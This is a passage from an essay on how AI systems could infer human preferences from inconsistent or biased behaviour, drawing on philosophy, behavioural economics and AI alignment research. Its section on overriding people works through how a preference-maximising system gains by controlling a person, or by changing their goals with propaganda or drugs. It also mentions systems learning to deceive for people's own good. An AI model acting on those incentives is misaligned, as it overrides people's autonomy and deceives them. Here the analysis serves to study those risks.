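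| Chocolate | Bid after hearing 60 | Bid after hearing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Milk, "sweet" | €50 | €30 |
| Dark, "sour" | €40 | €20 |

The obvious explanation is that this person prefers milk chocolate and that anchoring shifts each bid by €10. But the same bids fit six explanations:

| Favourite chocolate | Effect of the number | Effect of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | Bias | None |
| Milk | Taste | None |
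| Dark | Bias | Bias |
| Dark | Taste | Bias |
| Dark | Bias | Taste |
| Dark | Taste | Taste |

A taste for the number means the person enjoys naming a price close to one they have just heard. A taste for the words means they enjoy chocolate more when someone calls it sweet and less when someone calls it sour. Where the table says "bias", the number or the words change the bid but not the person's enjoyment.

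An experimenter could try to separate these explanations by letting the bidder choose which number to hear. Someone who enjoys matching numbers should ask for 0, so that they can match it with a lower bid. Someone who knows they are prone to anchoring should ask for the price they would have bid anyway. Armstrong replies that even this result is informative only if the observer assumes that people want to keep their money and are fairly good at doing so. Otherwise, the observer can explain any choice by assuming the bidder has another taste. These assumptions seem safe and don't require an opinion about whether people ought to enjoy matching numbers, but a system that learns from behaviour has to get them from a source other than behaviour.

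Armstrong then asks why almost everyone calls anchoring a bias. He imagines the seller complimenting or insulting the bidders instead of mentioning a number, first in private and then in a broadcast to the whole world. He expects compliments to raise bids too, although he hasn't tested this. He would call the response to a random number a bias, the response to public compliments or insults perfectly rational, and the response to private ones something in between.

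His explanation is that people understand themselves through stories about a few strong emotions, such as shame and joy. A random number in a quiet classroom has nothing to do with these emotions, so people dismiss its effect. He proposes first training a system to recognise the main emotions and stories, then letting it use them to interpret what people say.

Such a system would probably agree with ordinary judgements more often than one that gave every statement equal weight. It would also inherit a view about what matters, because it would treat a small wish unconnected to any larger story as a quirk. Armstrong acknowledges that different people and cultures would tell the stories differently. The smoker's life fits at least two stories that involve strong emotions, one about a person fighting to escape a habit and the other about someone who won't let doctors spoil an evening with friends.

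### Wanting a different desire

Many people who want a cigarette also wish they didn't want it. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, calls the desire to smoke a *first-order desire* and a desire about one's own desires a *second-order desire*. A second-order desire needn't be a wish to act differently. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand them, without wanting to take the drug. Frankfurt is mainly interested in *second-order volitions*, which are wishes for a particular desire to be the one that moves a person to act.

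He describes three addicts who all give in to the same irresistible craving:

- The unwilling addict also wants to refrain, and wants that desire to win.
- The willing addict is delighted with the addiction and would revive the craving if it faded.
- The *wanton* addict doesn't care which desire wins.

In Frankfurt's view, the unwilling addict identifies with the desire to refrain and so makes it "more truly his own". This identification seems to be what an observer needs to tell bias from preference. A helpful system could keep the drug away from the unwilling addict and leave the willing one alone, basing both decisions on each addict's own attitudes.

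But Frankfurt was explaining free will, not how to help people, and he did not claim that second-order volitions are wise. He accepts that people can form them carelessly, deceive themselves about them or have several that conflict. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) objects that a second-order volition is just another desire, so adding it to the conflict increases "the number of contenders". Someone could be as indifferent to their second-order desires as the wanton addict is to first-order ones.

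Adding another level of preference doesn't remove the difficulty. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, in a passage reproduced in *Stanovich on CEV*, describes a smoker called John who prefers to smoke, would prefer not to want to, and prefers the second preference to the first. Two levels of preference oppose John's smoking, but Watson could ask why they should outrank the one that favours it. Frankfurt answers that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire, which leaves nothing further to ask. Watson finds this arbitrary, and adds that if commitment is what matters, people can commit directly to a course of action without forming desires about their desires.

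Watson distinguishes instead between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit their opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. A person's values are the principles and aims they would describe, in a cool and honest moment, as making for a good and defensible life. Unlike the craving, the smoker's wish to quit reflects their values if it comes from such a judgement, but not if it comes only from guilt absorbed in childhood. Watson gives the similar example of someone who recoils from divorce out of habit but sees no justification for staying married.

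The observer would therefore do better to ask what the smoker would say in defence of quitting. The answer may not favour quitting. Watson points out that people value eating partly because they get hungry, and would lose something if tasteless capsules replaced their meals. A smoker who loves a cigarette after dinner may value it in the same way, and a nicotine patch would then be a poor substitute. Another smoker may praise cigarettes only while craving one. Watson recognises that a desire can temporarily affect someone's judgement, so an observer would need to ask the smoker at different times.

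Watson's account explains what it means for people to be obstructed by their own desires. A system that used it to decide whom to help would also need the principle that cool judgements should prevail. A smoker might object that in cool moments they forget how good it is to smoke with friends. Even people who accept the principle may hesitate to apply it. Watson imagines a man who believes his sexual desires are the devil's work and sees no reason at all to act on them. On Watson's account, those desires conflict with the man's values, so an observer who would rather not help him suppress them is relying on a different view of what makes a life good.

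### Whether people want to be consistent

Suppose the smoker still wants both things after calm reflection. Armstrong argues that consistency matters only to the extent that people want it, whereas an economist might say that the smoker has to choose. Armstrong's own favourite film depends on his mood, and he wants to keep all but some of his worst moods. A changing favourite isn't an error that needs correcting if the person doesn't want a single favourite film.

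He illustrates the choices an observer faces with a person who wants a certain amount of company each week. The observer could dismiss this wish as an error, on the grounds that people either want company or don't. The observer could also accept it as a genuine preference about an average, or treat company as a means to something else, such as feeling connected. An observer who dismissed too many wishes as errors would conclude that the person has no preferences, while one who accepted too many would count every passing mood as a value. Treating too many wishes as means would reduce the person to a few simple variables, and a system might then supply the feeling of connection with drugs instead of friends.

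If someone gives up smoking every January and starts again every summer, the observer would need to know whether the pattern bothers them. If it doesn't, the inconsistency alone gives a system no reason to overrule either choice. Most people probably want some consistency, since participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment usually selected the axioms they were offered. But those axioms were rules for choosing between lotteries, and people may not want similar rules for their social lives. Even a smoker who badly wants to be consistent could become consistent either by quitting for good or by giving up the January attempts.

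### Reading Alice's mind

An observer who could look inside a person's head might not have to rely on what the person says. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate what this could add with an imagined poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, kings and tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two missing tens. That is one of the 990 pairs of cards he could have, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

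If Alice wants to win money, she has presumably judged from the odds that Bob's hand is weaker. If she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win a large sum, she has judged from his manner that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and Alice acts rationally in both cases.

Now suppose Alice is running a computer program. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50 percent. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50 percent. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who read the code would know whether Alice wanted the money or Bob. If Alice is human, we could instead watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting her behaviour would rely on many assumptions about people.

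Reading the code also requires an assumption, because "chance of winning" is only a programmer's name for a variable. Without the names, the money program calculates some number from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. That number could be a good estimate of Alice's chance of winning, which would mean she wants money, or a terrible estimate of her chance of losing, which would mean she wants Bob to win. Connecting internal symbols to what they mean is called the *symbol grounding* problem. It is harder when the observer is studying a person rather than a program, because the observer must first work out what the symbols in a brain are.

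A reasonable solution is to assume that a symbol usually stands for whatever it reliably tracks. The number goes up when Alice has a strong hand, so it is much more natural to interpret it as her chance of winning. This is an assumption about how minds represent the world, and people can accept it without an opinion on whether Alice should prefer love to money. Evidence from inside the head could therefore answer the question about Alice with very little normative judgement.

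Alice's case is also easy because each program contains only one goal. The smoker has two, so even a perfect reading of the smoker's brain would leave the shopping system to choose between the craving and the resolve.

### Experiments on the user

An observer could change a person's situation and see what they do. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this with passive observation using a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard model of learning by trial and error. A simulated user repeatedly chooses between several slot machines. Machine *k* pays out with probability μ<sub>*k*</sub>, which the user has to learn. On each round, the user makes a random guess at each machine's probability, based on their current beliefs, and plays the machine with the highest guess. The observer sees which machines the user plays but not whether the machines pay out.

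Some users have a fixed bias in how they perceive the results. They notice a payout with probability *u* and mistake a failure for a payout with probability *v*. To such a user, machine *k* seems to pay with probability

$$\nu_k = u\,\mu_k + v\,(1-\mu_k)$$

With *u* = 0.75 and *v* = 0.15, for example, machines that pay 20, 50, 60 and 35 percent of the time seem to pay 27, 45, 51 and 36 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user acts exactly like an unbiased user whose machines really do pay at those rates:

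1. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to choose each machine.
2. Whichever machine they choose, both are equally likely to perceive a payout.
3. If they perceive the same result, they update their beliefs in the same way and face the next round with identical beliefs.
4. Repeating the argument shows that every sequence of choices is equally likely for both users, however long they play.

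The simulations matched the proof. Several classifiers, including the best possible one, identified the biased users from up to 800 rounds of choices with an accuracy of 0.500, no better than chance. An observer who could also see the payouts did learn which users were biased, so the result depends on the observer not knowing what the machines pay.

In the example above, the bias does little harm to an observer who only wants to know which machine is best for the user, because the machine that pays 60 percent still seems best. But if *u* is 0.3 and *v* is 0.8, the user is more likely to perceive a payout when a machine fails than when it pays, so the worst machine seems best. An observer who assumed this user was unbiased would steer them towards it.

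Biechy and colleagues also study a form of confirmation bias that depends on what the user believes. These users notice every payout, but the more they expect a machine to pay, the more likely they are to mistake its failures for payouts. They can become stuck on a bad machine forever, because each misperceived failure makes them more confident in it. In one simulation of 1,000 rounds, they lost 17 times as much expected reward as unbiased users. Nobody has established whether an observer could detect this bias just by watching.

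An observer who can interfere can expose the bias by making the user's favourite machine fail every time. Suppose two users expect a machine to pay out five times in six, and it then fails 16 times in a row. The unbiased user's estimate falls from 83 percent to 23 percent. If the biased user perceives all 16 failures as payouts, their estimate rises to 95 percent. The unbiased user is then likely to switch to another machine, while the biased user keeps playing.

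In simulations, the observer could identify 95 percent of users correctly after about 16 rounds if it forced them to keep playing the machine. When users chose freely and the observer only made the machine fail, this took about 27 rounds. Unbiased users experienced about 10 forced failures on average when they chose freely, compared with 16 when the observer also controlled their choices.

These figures are for users who were almost certain to misperceive a failure. When the bias was much weaker, the free version did not reach the same accuracy within 600 rounds. The test also cannot detect a fixed bias that makes a user overlook some payouts but never mistake a failure for a payout, because forced failures look the same to that user as to an unbiased one.

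The test also assumes that every user is one of the types in the model and cares only about payouts. Someone who enjoyed the machine's lights and music would keep playing through 16 failures, and the test would classify this taste as a bias. A user who correctly suspected that someone had tampered with the machine might also keep playing and be classified as biased. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that real people's choices may reflect habits, attitudes to risk or changing goals, and they have not tested the method on human users.

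Biechy and colleagues also reject using it on people in this form. Sixteen failures in a row would annoy users and reduce their trust, and they say that developers should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests with people who have agreed to take part and can check the evidence against their beliefs.

An intervention can also change what someone does without revealing what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts and infers from the resulting sales that they really like the product. They propose counting a system as overriding people's preferences when it puts them in situations where they act badly by their own reward function. An observer can use this definition to distinguish manipulating people from informing them, but only if the observer already knows the reward function.

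Biechy and colleagues' users want payouts but are wrong about how often they get them. This false perception is much easier to call an error than an unusual taste, because it can be judged against the users' own aim. The smoker might similarly believe that cigarettes always calm them down and forget the evenings when they don't. With the smoker's agreement, a doctor could ask them to record their mood before and after each cigarette for a month. If they lost interest in smoking after reading the notes, the false belief was probably part of the reason they smoked. But if they accepted everything in the notes and still smoked, there would be no false perception left to correct.

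## What a system may do when the classification is unsettled

The system that does the smoker's shopping has to place an order every week, whether or not anyone has worked out which of the smoker's choices were mistakes. Economists face the same problem when they advise governments, and they have proposed several ways to act without settling the question. AI researchers have added others. These proposals require less judgement about what people really want than preference purification does, but each still requires some.

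### Ranking only where choices agree

Bernheim and the economist Antonio Rangel proposed ranking two options only when a person's choices never conflict about them. Option *x* beats *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. In the notation of Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference?*, let *C*(*A*, *d*) be whatever the person picks from menu *A* in frame *d*, and let *G* be the welfare-relevant domain, the choices that still count as evidence. Then

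$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(A,d)\ \text{ for every } (A,d) \in G \text{ with } x, y \in A$$

In Bernheim's example, Norma chooses between an apple, a pear, a banana and an orange. Suppose she ranks them in that order before lunch, but puts the banana ahead of the pear after lunch.

| Pair | Before lunch | After lunch | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or pear | Apple | Apple | Apple is better |
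| Apple or banana | Apple | Apple | Apple is better |
| Apple or orange | Apple | Apple | Apple is better |
| Pear or orange | Pear | Pear | Pear is better |
| Banana or orange | Banana | Banana | Banana is better |
| Pear or banana | Pear | Banana | None |

If Norma has an orange, a helper can swap it for any of the other fruits and be sure of making her better off. The relation does not determine whether swapping a pear for a banana would make her better off.

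When the options have prices, the result is a range. Suppose one student had named both median prices from the coffee mug experiment, $3.12 and $7.12. The mug would then be worth somewhere between those amounts to that student. Supplying it would be worthwhile if it cost $2 and wasteful if it cost $8. If it cost $5, we couldn't tell from the range whether supplying it was worthwhile.

Bernheim shows that *P*\* is the only relation that meets three requirements:

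1. It contains no cycles.
2. It ranks *x* above *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available.
3. It never ranks something the person chose, within the welfare-relevant domain, below another option on the same menu.

To see why, suppose some other relation ranked *x* above *y*, although the person once chose *y* when *x* was available. That would break the third requirement. So the relation can rank only the pairs that *P*\* ranks, and the second requirement means it must rank all of them. Bernheim defends the third requirement on the grounds that economists should already have removed every mistake they can identify. All judgements about mistakes must therefore be made in that earlier step, before the theorem is applied.

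Ferreira's example shows how much the result depends on that step. Norah chooses an apple over a Snickers bar a week in advance, but takes the Snickers when the time comes. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, between 62 and 82 percent of the people who had chosen a healthy snack in advance likewise switched to an unhealthy one on the day. If both of Norah's choices count, the relation ranks neither snack above the other. If an economist discards the second choice because immediate food makes people impulsive, the relation ranks the apple higher. If Norah later says that she would want to repeat only the second choice, and the economist discards the first, it ranks the Snickers higher.

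Ferreira favours letting people decide which of their own choices count by confirming them or not. For example, someone who smokes every day may say she would like to quit. She keeps choosing to smoke but doesn't confirm those choices, so Ferreira would draw no conclusion about whether smoking or quitting is better for her. A government could then leave cigarettes legal and offer her free consultations with a specialist. That seems sensible, but the method treats as final whatever people think when asked, and Joe would confirm the fruit if asked at the mirror and the cake if asked at the counter.

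Keeping every choice also has a drawback, because once the data cover every pair of options, further choices can remove rankings but never add any. If Norma once grabs an orange by accident when an apple is available, the relation no longer ranks apples above oranges. An economist who wants useful advice will therefore be tempted to discard choices. Bernheim suggests repeating the analysis under different views of which choices count, to show which conclusions depend on which view. For the smoker, a cheap packet might rank above an expensive packet of the same brand under every view, but whether to buy one at all would still depend on the view.

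### Treating both choices as legitimate

More evidence may not help when the relation leaves two options unranked. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that there may be nothing more to find out. People's desires for taste and health, like the flat-hunter's values, may be too vague to determine a single correct balance.

Thoma's choice of milk depends on the coffee machine's default setting and on whether something has just reminded her to live more healthily. Choosing skimmed and choosing full-fat may both be permissible ways of trading taste against health. If she always prefers both to cream, whoever stocks the office fridge can buy either milk instead of cream. Thoma would presume that conflicting choices are all legitimate unless there are "specific grounds" for thinking that one was a mistake, such as a false belief.

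Sometimes the grounds for calling a choice a mistake are obvious. Bernheim describes American visitors to London who look left, see no traffic and step in front of a bus coming from the right. They misunderstood the situation and would have stayed on the kerb if they had looked the other way. In other cases, economists have assumed a mistake too quickly. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that people buy less when shops include sales tax in the displayed price, and they treated purchases made when the tax wasn't displayed as distorted. But their own survey of shoppers leaving the store found that people knew about the tax. Bernheim suggests that the price tag may have made them think harder about what else they could do with the money. The shoppers might also have known the tax rate and forgotten it at the shelf, which would be a mistake, but economists would need evidence that they forgot.

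The smoker's case may offer specific grounds for discounting some choices. Bernheim and Rangel cite research on a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards. Addictive substances make this system exaggerate the connection between a cue, such as a friend's lighter, and the pleasure that follows. An economist who accepts this evidence can disregard the smoker's choices to smoke among friends and still treat the payment for the course as evidence of preference. Bernheim stresses that the evidence concerns addiction and doesn't justify calling every impatient choice a mistake. The evidence also gives no reason to overrule a smoker who enjoys each cigarette exactly as much as expected.

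Thoma's presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges a mistake. She assumes that economists should defer to people's own views of their interests, but a doctor who cared more about preventing illness might put the burden on the other side. She also worries that her position permits a helper to correct people's choice of means while deferring to them about ends. If we defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them, she asks, why not also defer when they are wrong about how to get it?

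The presumption is also permissive. If skimmed and full-fat milk are equally legitimate choices, the office manager may always buy whichever earns a discount. This hardly matters for milk, but a shopping system funded by a tobacco company could resolve every one of the smoker's conflicts in favour of cigarettes without clearly acting against the smoker's interests on any single occasion.

### Valuing what people are free to choose

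In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Robert Sugden proposes judging policies by whether they give each person the opportunity "to satisfy whatever preferences he then wants to act on", without trying to rank the options themselves. By this criterion, a set of options is better than any smaller set it contains. If the cafeteria sells only cake and then adds fruit, Joe gains an opportunity whichever he would choose and however the food is arranged. If it replaces the cake with fruit, the criterion doesn't rank the two menus because neither contains the other.

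This approach relies on an ideal that Sugden calls the responsible agent. A responsible agent regards their future preferences as their own, even ones they can't predict or would now like to be different, and so doesn't want to restrict their future options.

The economist Christian Schubert objects that many people do want to restrict themselves. One of his reasons is that too much choice can be a burden, and he cites an experiment in which shoppers bought less jam after a tasting booth offered 24 kinds instead of six. Sugden replies that later research did not replicate the result, and that Amazon and Walmart have prospered by offering enormous ranges of products.

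Sugden concedes more about temptation. Some people would choose to have others restrain them from consuming harmful and addictive products. They can buy restraints on the market, but they can also buy ways to escape them, so a restraint may work only if the law prohibits some sales. Sugden accepts that his criterion may need amending for such people. But he considers them exceptional, and complains that critics neglect the much larger number who choose inconsistently and do not want to be restrained.

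This is a good answer for Norma and her fruit, but the smoker who paid for a course is an exception. Suppose the smoker tells the shopping system on Sunday to refuse any cigarette orders that week, then orders a packet on Friday. The criterion, as it stands, favours filling the order because it gives priority to the smoker's preference at the time of buying, without establishing which request was the mistake. Someone who thinks Sunday's request should prevail isn't wrong about any facts.

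The criterion also can't determine whether the standing order should include cigarettes. If the smoker can add or remove them with one tap, their opportunities are the same under either default, but one default may lead to far more smoking than the other.

### Hedging between explanations

A system could instead keep several decompositions of the smoker's behaviour and avoid acts that would be very bad under any of them. Suppose it keeps the three original accounts, in which the smoker wants to smoke, wants to quit, or wants cigarettes only with friends. It can order the usual packets, none, or just enough for evenings out. The table gives invented figures for how much reward the smoker would lose from each order, compared with the best order under each account.

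| Order | Wants to smoke | Wants to quit | Wants to smoke only with friends | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual packets | 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| None | 10 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Enough for evenings out | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A system that minimises the worst-case loss orders enough for evenings out. So does one that gives the accounts equal weight and minimises the average loss, which is 3 for that order, 4.7 for no cigarettes and 5.3 for the usual packets. But if "wants to smoke" gets 80 percent of the weight and the other two accounts get 10 percent each, the usual packets have the lowest average loss, at 1.6. If "wants to quit" gets the 80 percent, ordering none has the lowest, at 1.4. Watching the smoker for longer won't correct the weights, because all three accounts predict the same behaviour.

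Looking only at the worst case requires no weights, but the answer then depends on which accounts are on the list. If a designer deletes "wants to smoke" on the grounds that nobody could really want to ruin their lungs, the worst case for ordering none falls to 4 and it becomes the best choice. If the designer then restores that account and adds the "anti-greedy" smoker, who wants cigarettes at home and none with friends but always does the opposite, the worst case for ordering for evenings out also becomes 10. Every order then has the same worst case, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

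This is a small instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a system can't find a safe policy if it doesn't rule out any reward functions. Ruling out the anti-greedy account seems harmless because it depends on an assumption about how minds work that almost everyone shares, but ruling out "wants to smoke" depends on a view about what is worth wanting.

Behaviour also doesn't fix the scale of a reward function, so it can't show whether a smoker who wants to quit has more at stake than one who wants to smoke. If the losses under "wants to quit" are three times as large, the worst-case losses become 30 for the usual packets, 10 for none and 15 for evenings out, and the cautious system orders none. The designer has to decide how to compare losses between the two accounts.

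Hedging can still be worthwhile. Armstrong and Mindermann say that staying nearly agnostic is desirable in some settings, because a system with the wrong model can make disastrous decisions with high confidence. A small order is also easy to change the following week.

### Overriding and exploiting people

Suppose the system is confident that the smoker wants to quit, and counts each occasion without a cigarette as worth 1. The smoker abstains on 5 occasions out of 100, for a total of 5. If the system could make the smoker abstain every time, through propaganda or drugs for example, the total would be 100.

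Armstrong and Mindermann make the general argument in an appendix. If a person with reward function *R* and policy π isn't fully rational, then

$$V_R^{\pi} < V_R^{*}$$

and a system that maximises *R* gains by taking control, if only to turn the person into a perfect pursuer of *R*. The gain equals the loss that the system attributes to the person's irrationality. A system that believed the smoker wanted to smoke would see only 5 lapses to correct, whereas one that believed the smoker wanted to quit would see 95. If the second system is wrong, it does the most damage just where it expects to do the most good.

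Even a fully rational person isn't safe. Suppose the system could make someone pursue a different reward function, *R<sup>a</sup>*, and sees a small probability ε that this is what the person would truly value once changed. The expected value of making the change is

$$\varepsilon\,V_{R^a}^{*} + (1-\varepsilon)\,V_R^{\pi^a}$$

where π<sup>*a*</sup> is the policy that best serves *R<sup>a</sup>*. Suppose the person can earn 100 if left alone. The new goal is so easy that it would yield 2,000, and pursuing it would still earn 90 by the person's original standards. With ε at 1 percent, changing the person is worth 20 + 89.1 = 109.1, so the system does it, although it is 99 percent sure that the person doesn't want the new goal. Setting ε to zero removes this incentive but not the earlier one.

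Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nothing in their mathematics corresponds to mental integrity or self-determination. Their definition of overriding also has no neutral starting point, so a system that fails to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding that person's reward function. A designer could add a restriction from outside the mathematics, such as letting the system inform and remind people but never deceive or drug them. This is a normative judgement about how to treat people. It doesn't require deciding which of the smoker's choices were mistakes, so people who disagree about that could probably still agree on the restriction.

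The argument applies most directly to systems with a great deal of power over people, but even a system that can only edit a shopping list can exploit what it knows. The bidder in Armstrong's auction offered €50 for milk chocolate after hearing the number 60 and €30 after hearing 0. A seller who learns that the bidder likes milk chocolate can profit by supplying it, which benefits them both. If the seller instead learns about the anchoring, they can collect another €20 by mentioning a high number, and give nothing in return. Methods that infer people's preferences by first modelling their biases therefore produce information that can be used against them, even when it is accurate. The classification still matters, because a bidder who likes to match the number they heard did get something for the €20.

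### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that AI should be aligned with preferences, since preferences change over time and conflict across contexts. They propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. They think developers already do something like this, since raters who compare a chatbot's answers mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not what they would want for themselves. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up the proposal and gives the examples of a tutor, which should meet the professional ethics of teaching, and a mediator, which should be impartial and follow fair procedures.

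For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from the ideal of a good human assistant, who doesn't assume certainty about what someone wants. When a choice is hard, such an assistant helps the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. The shopping system could likewise point out that the cigarettes and the course conflict, ask the smoker what to do, and carry out the answer. It could do this without having a complete ranking or claiming to have discovered the smoker's true preference.

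But the system must still learn each user's preferences, and under the ideal, a person's values can also take priority over their immediate requests. If the smoker asks for cigarettes at ten at night, halfway through the course, the system has to judge whether the request reflects or conflicts with the smoker's values. A good assistant should also let people's values change without manipulating them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious which changes are legitimate, and one of their hard cases is preferences that have adapted to an addictive environment.

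A standard could settle the matter by convention. For example, it could require the system to remind the smoker of the course once and then fill the order. This rule would not establish what the smoker really wants, but the people who negotiated it would still have decided how much protection smokers should get from their cravings.

A negotiation between people with harmful values may also end up endorsing those values. Kazeev and Phan (2026) raise this objection in *Position*, though they share the view that preferences are the wrong target. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns more generally that social norms can encode exclusion, domination or harm, so a designer who has described a norm still needs a reason to adopt it.

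Kazeev and Phan would start from non-negotiable requirements that an AI system be as competent as possible while remaining accurate, honest and lawful. They treat honesty as a strict limit because a system judged only by results would learn to deceive people for their own good. For instance, it would exaggerate how well a treatment works, because overconfident patients are more likely to stick to it. Under their rule, the shopping system couldn't tell the smoker that the course works for nearly everyone, even if the lie would help. This would block some of the ways of taking control that worry Armstrong and Mindermann.

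It would not determine whether to buy the cigarettes. Kazeev and Phan judge whether an answer is competent by the user's goal, and where that goal is in dispute, they regard choosing one as a legitimate trade-off between values. They also defend their requirements as what people aspire to on reflection rather than what they reward in the moment. Most people would accept that priority for honesty, but a smoker who values evenings with friends may not accept it for cigarettes.
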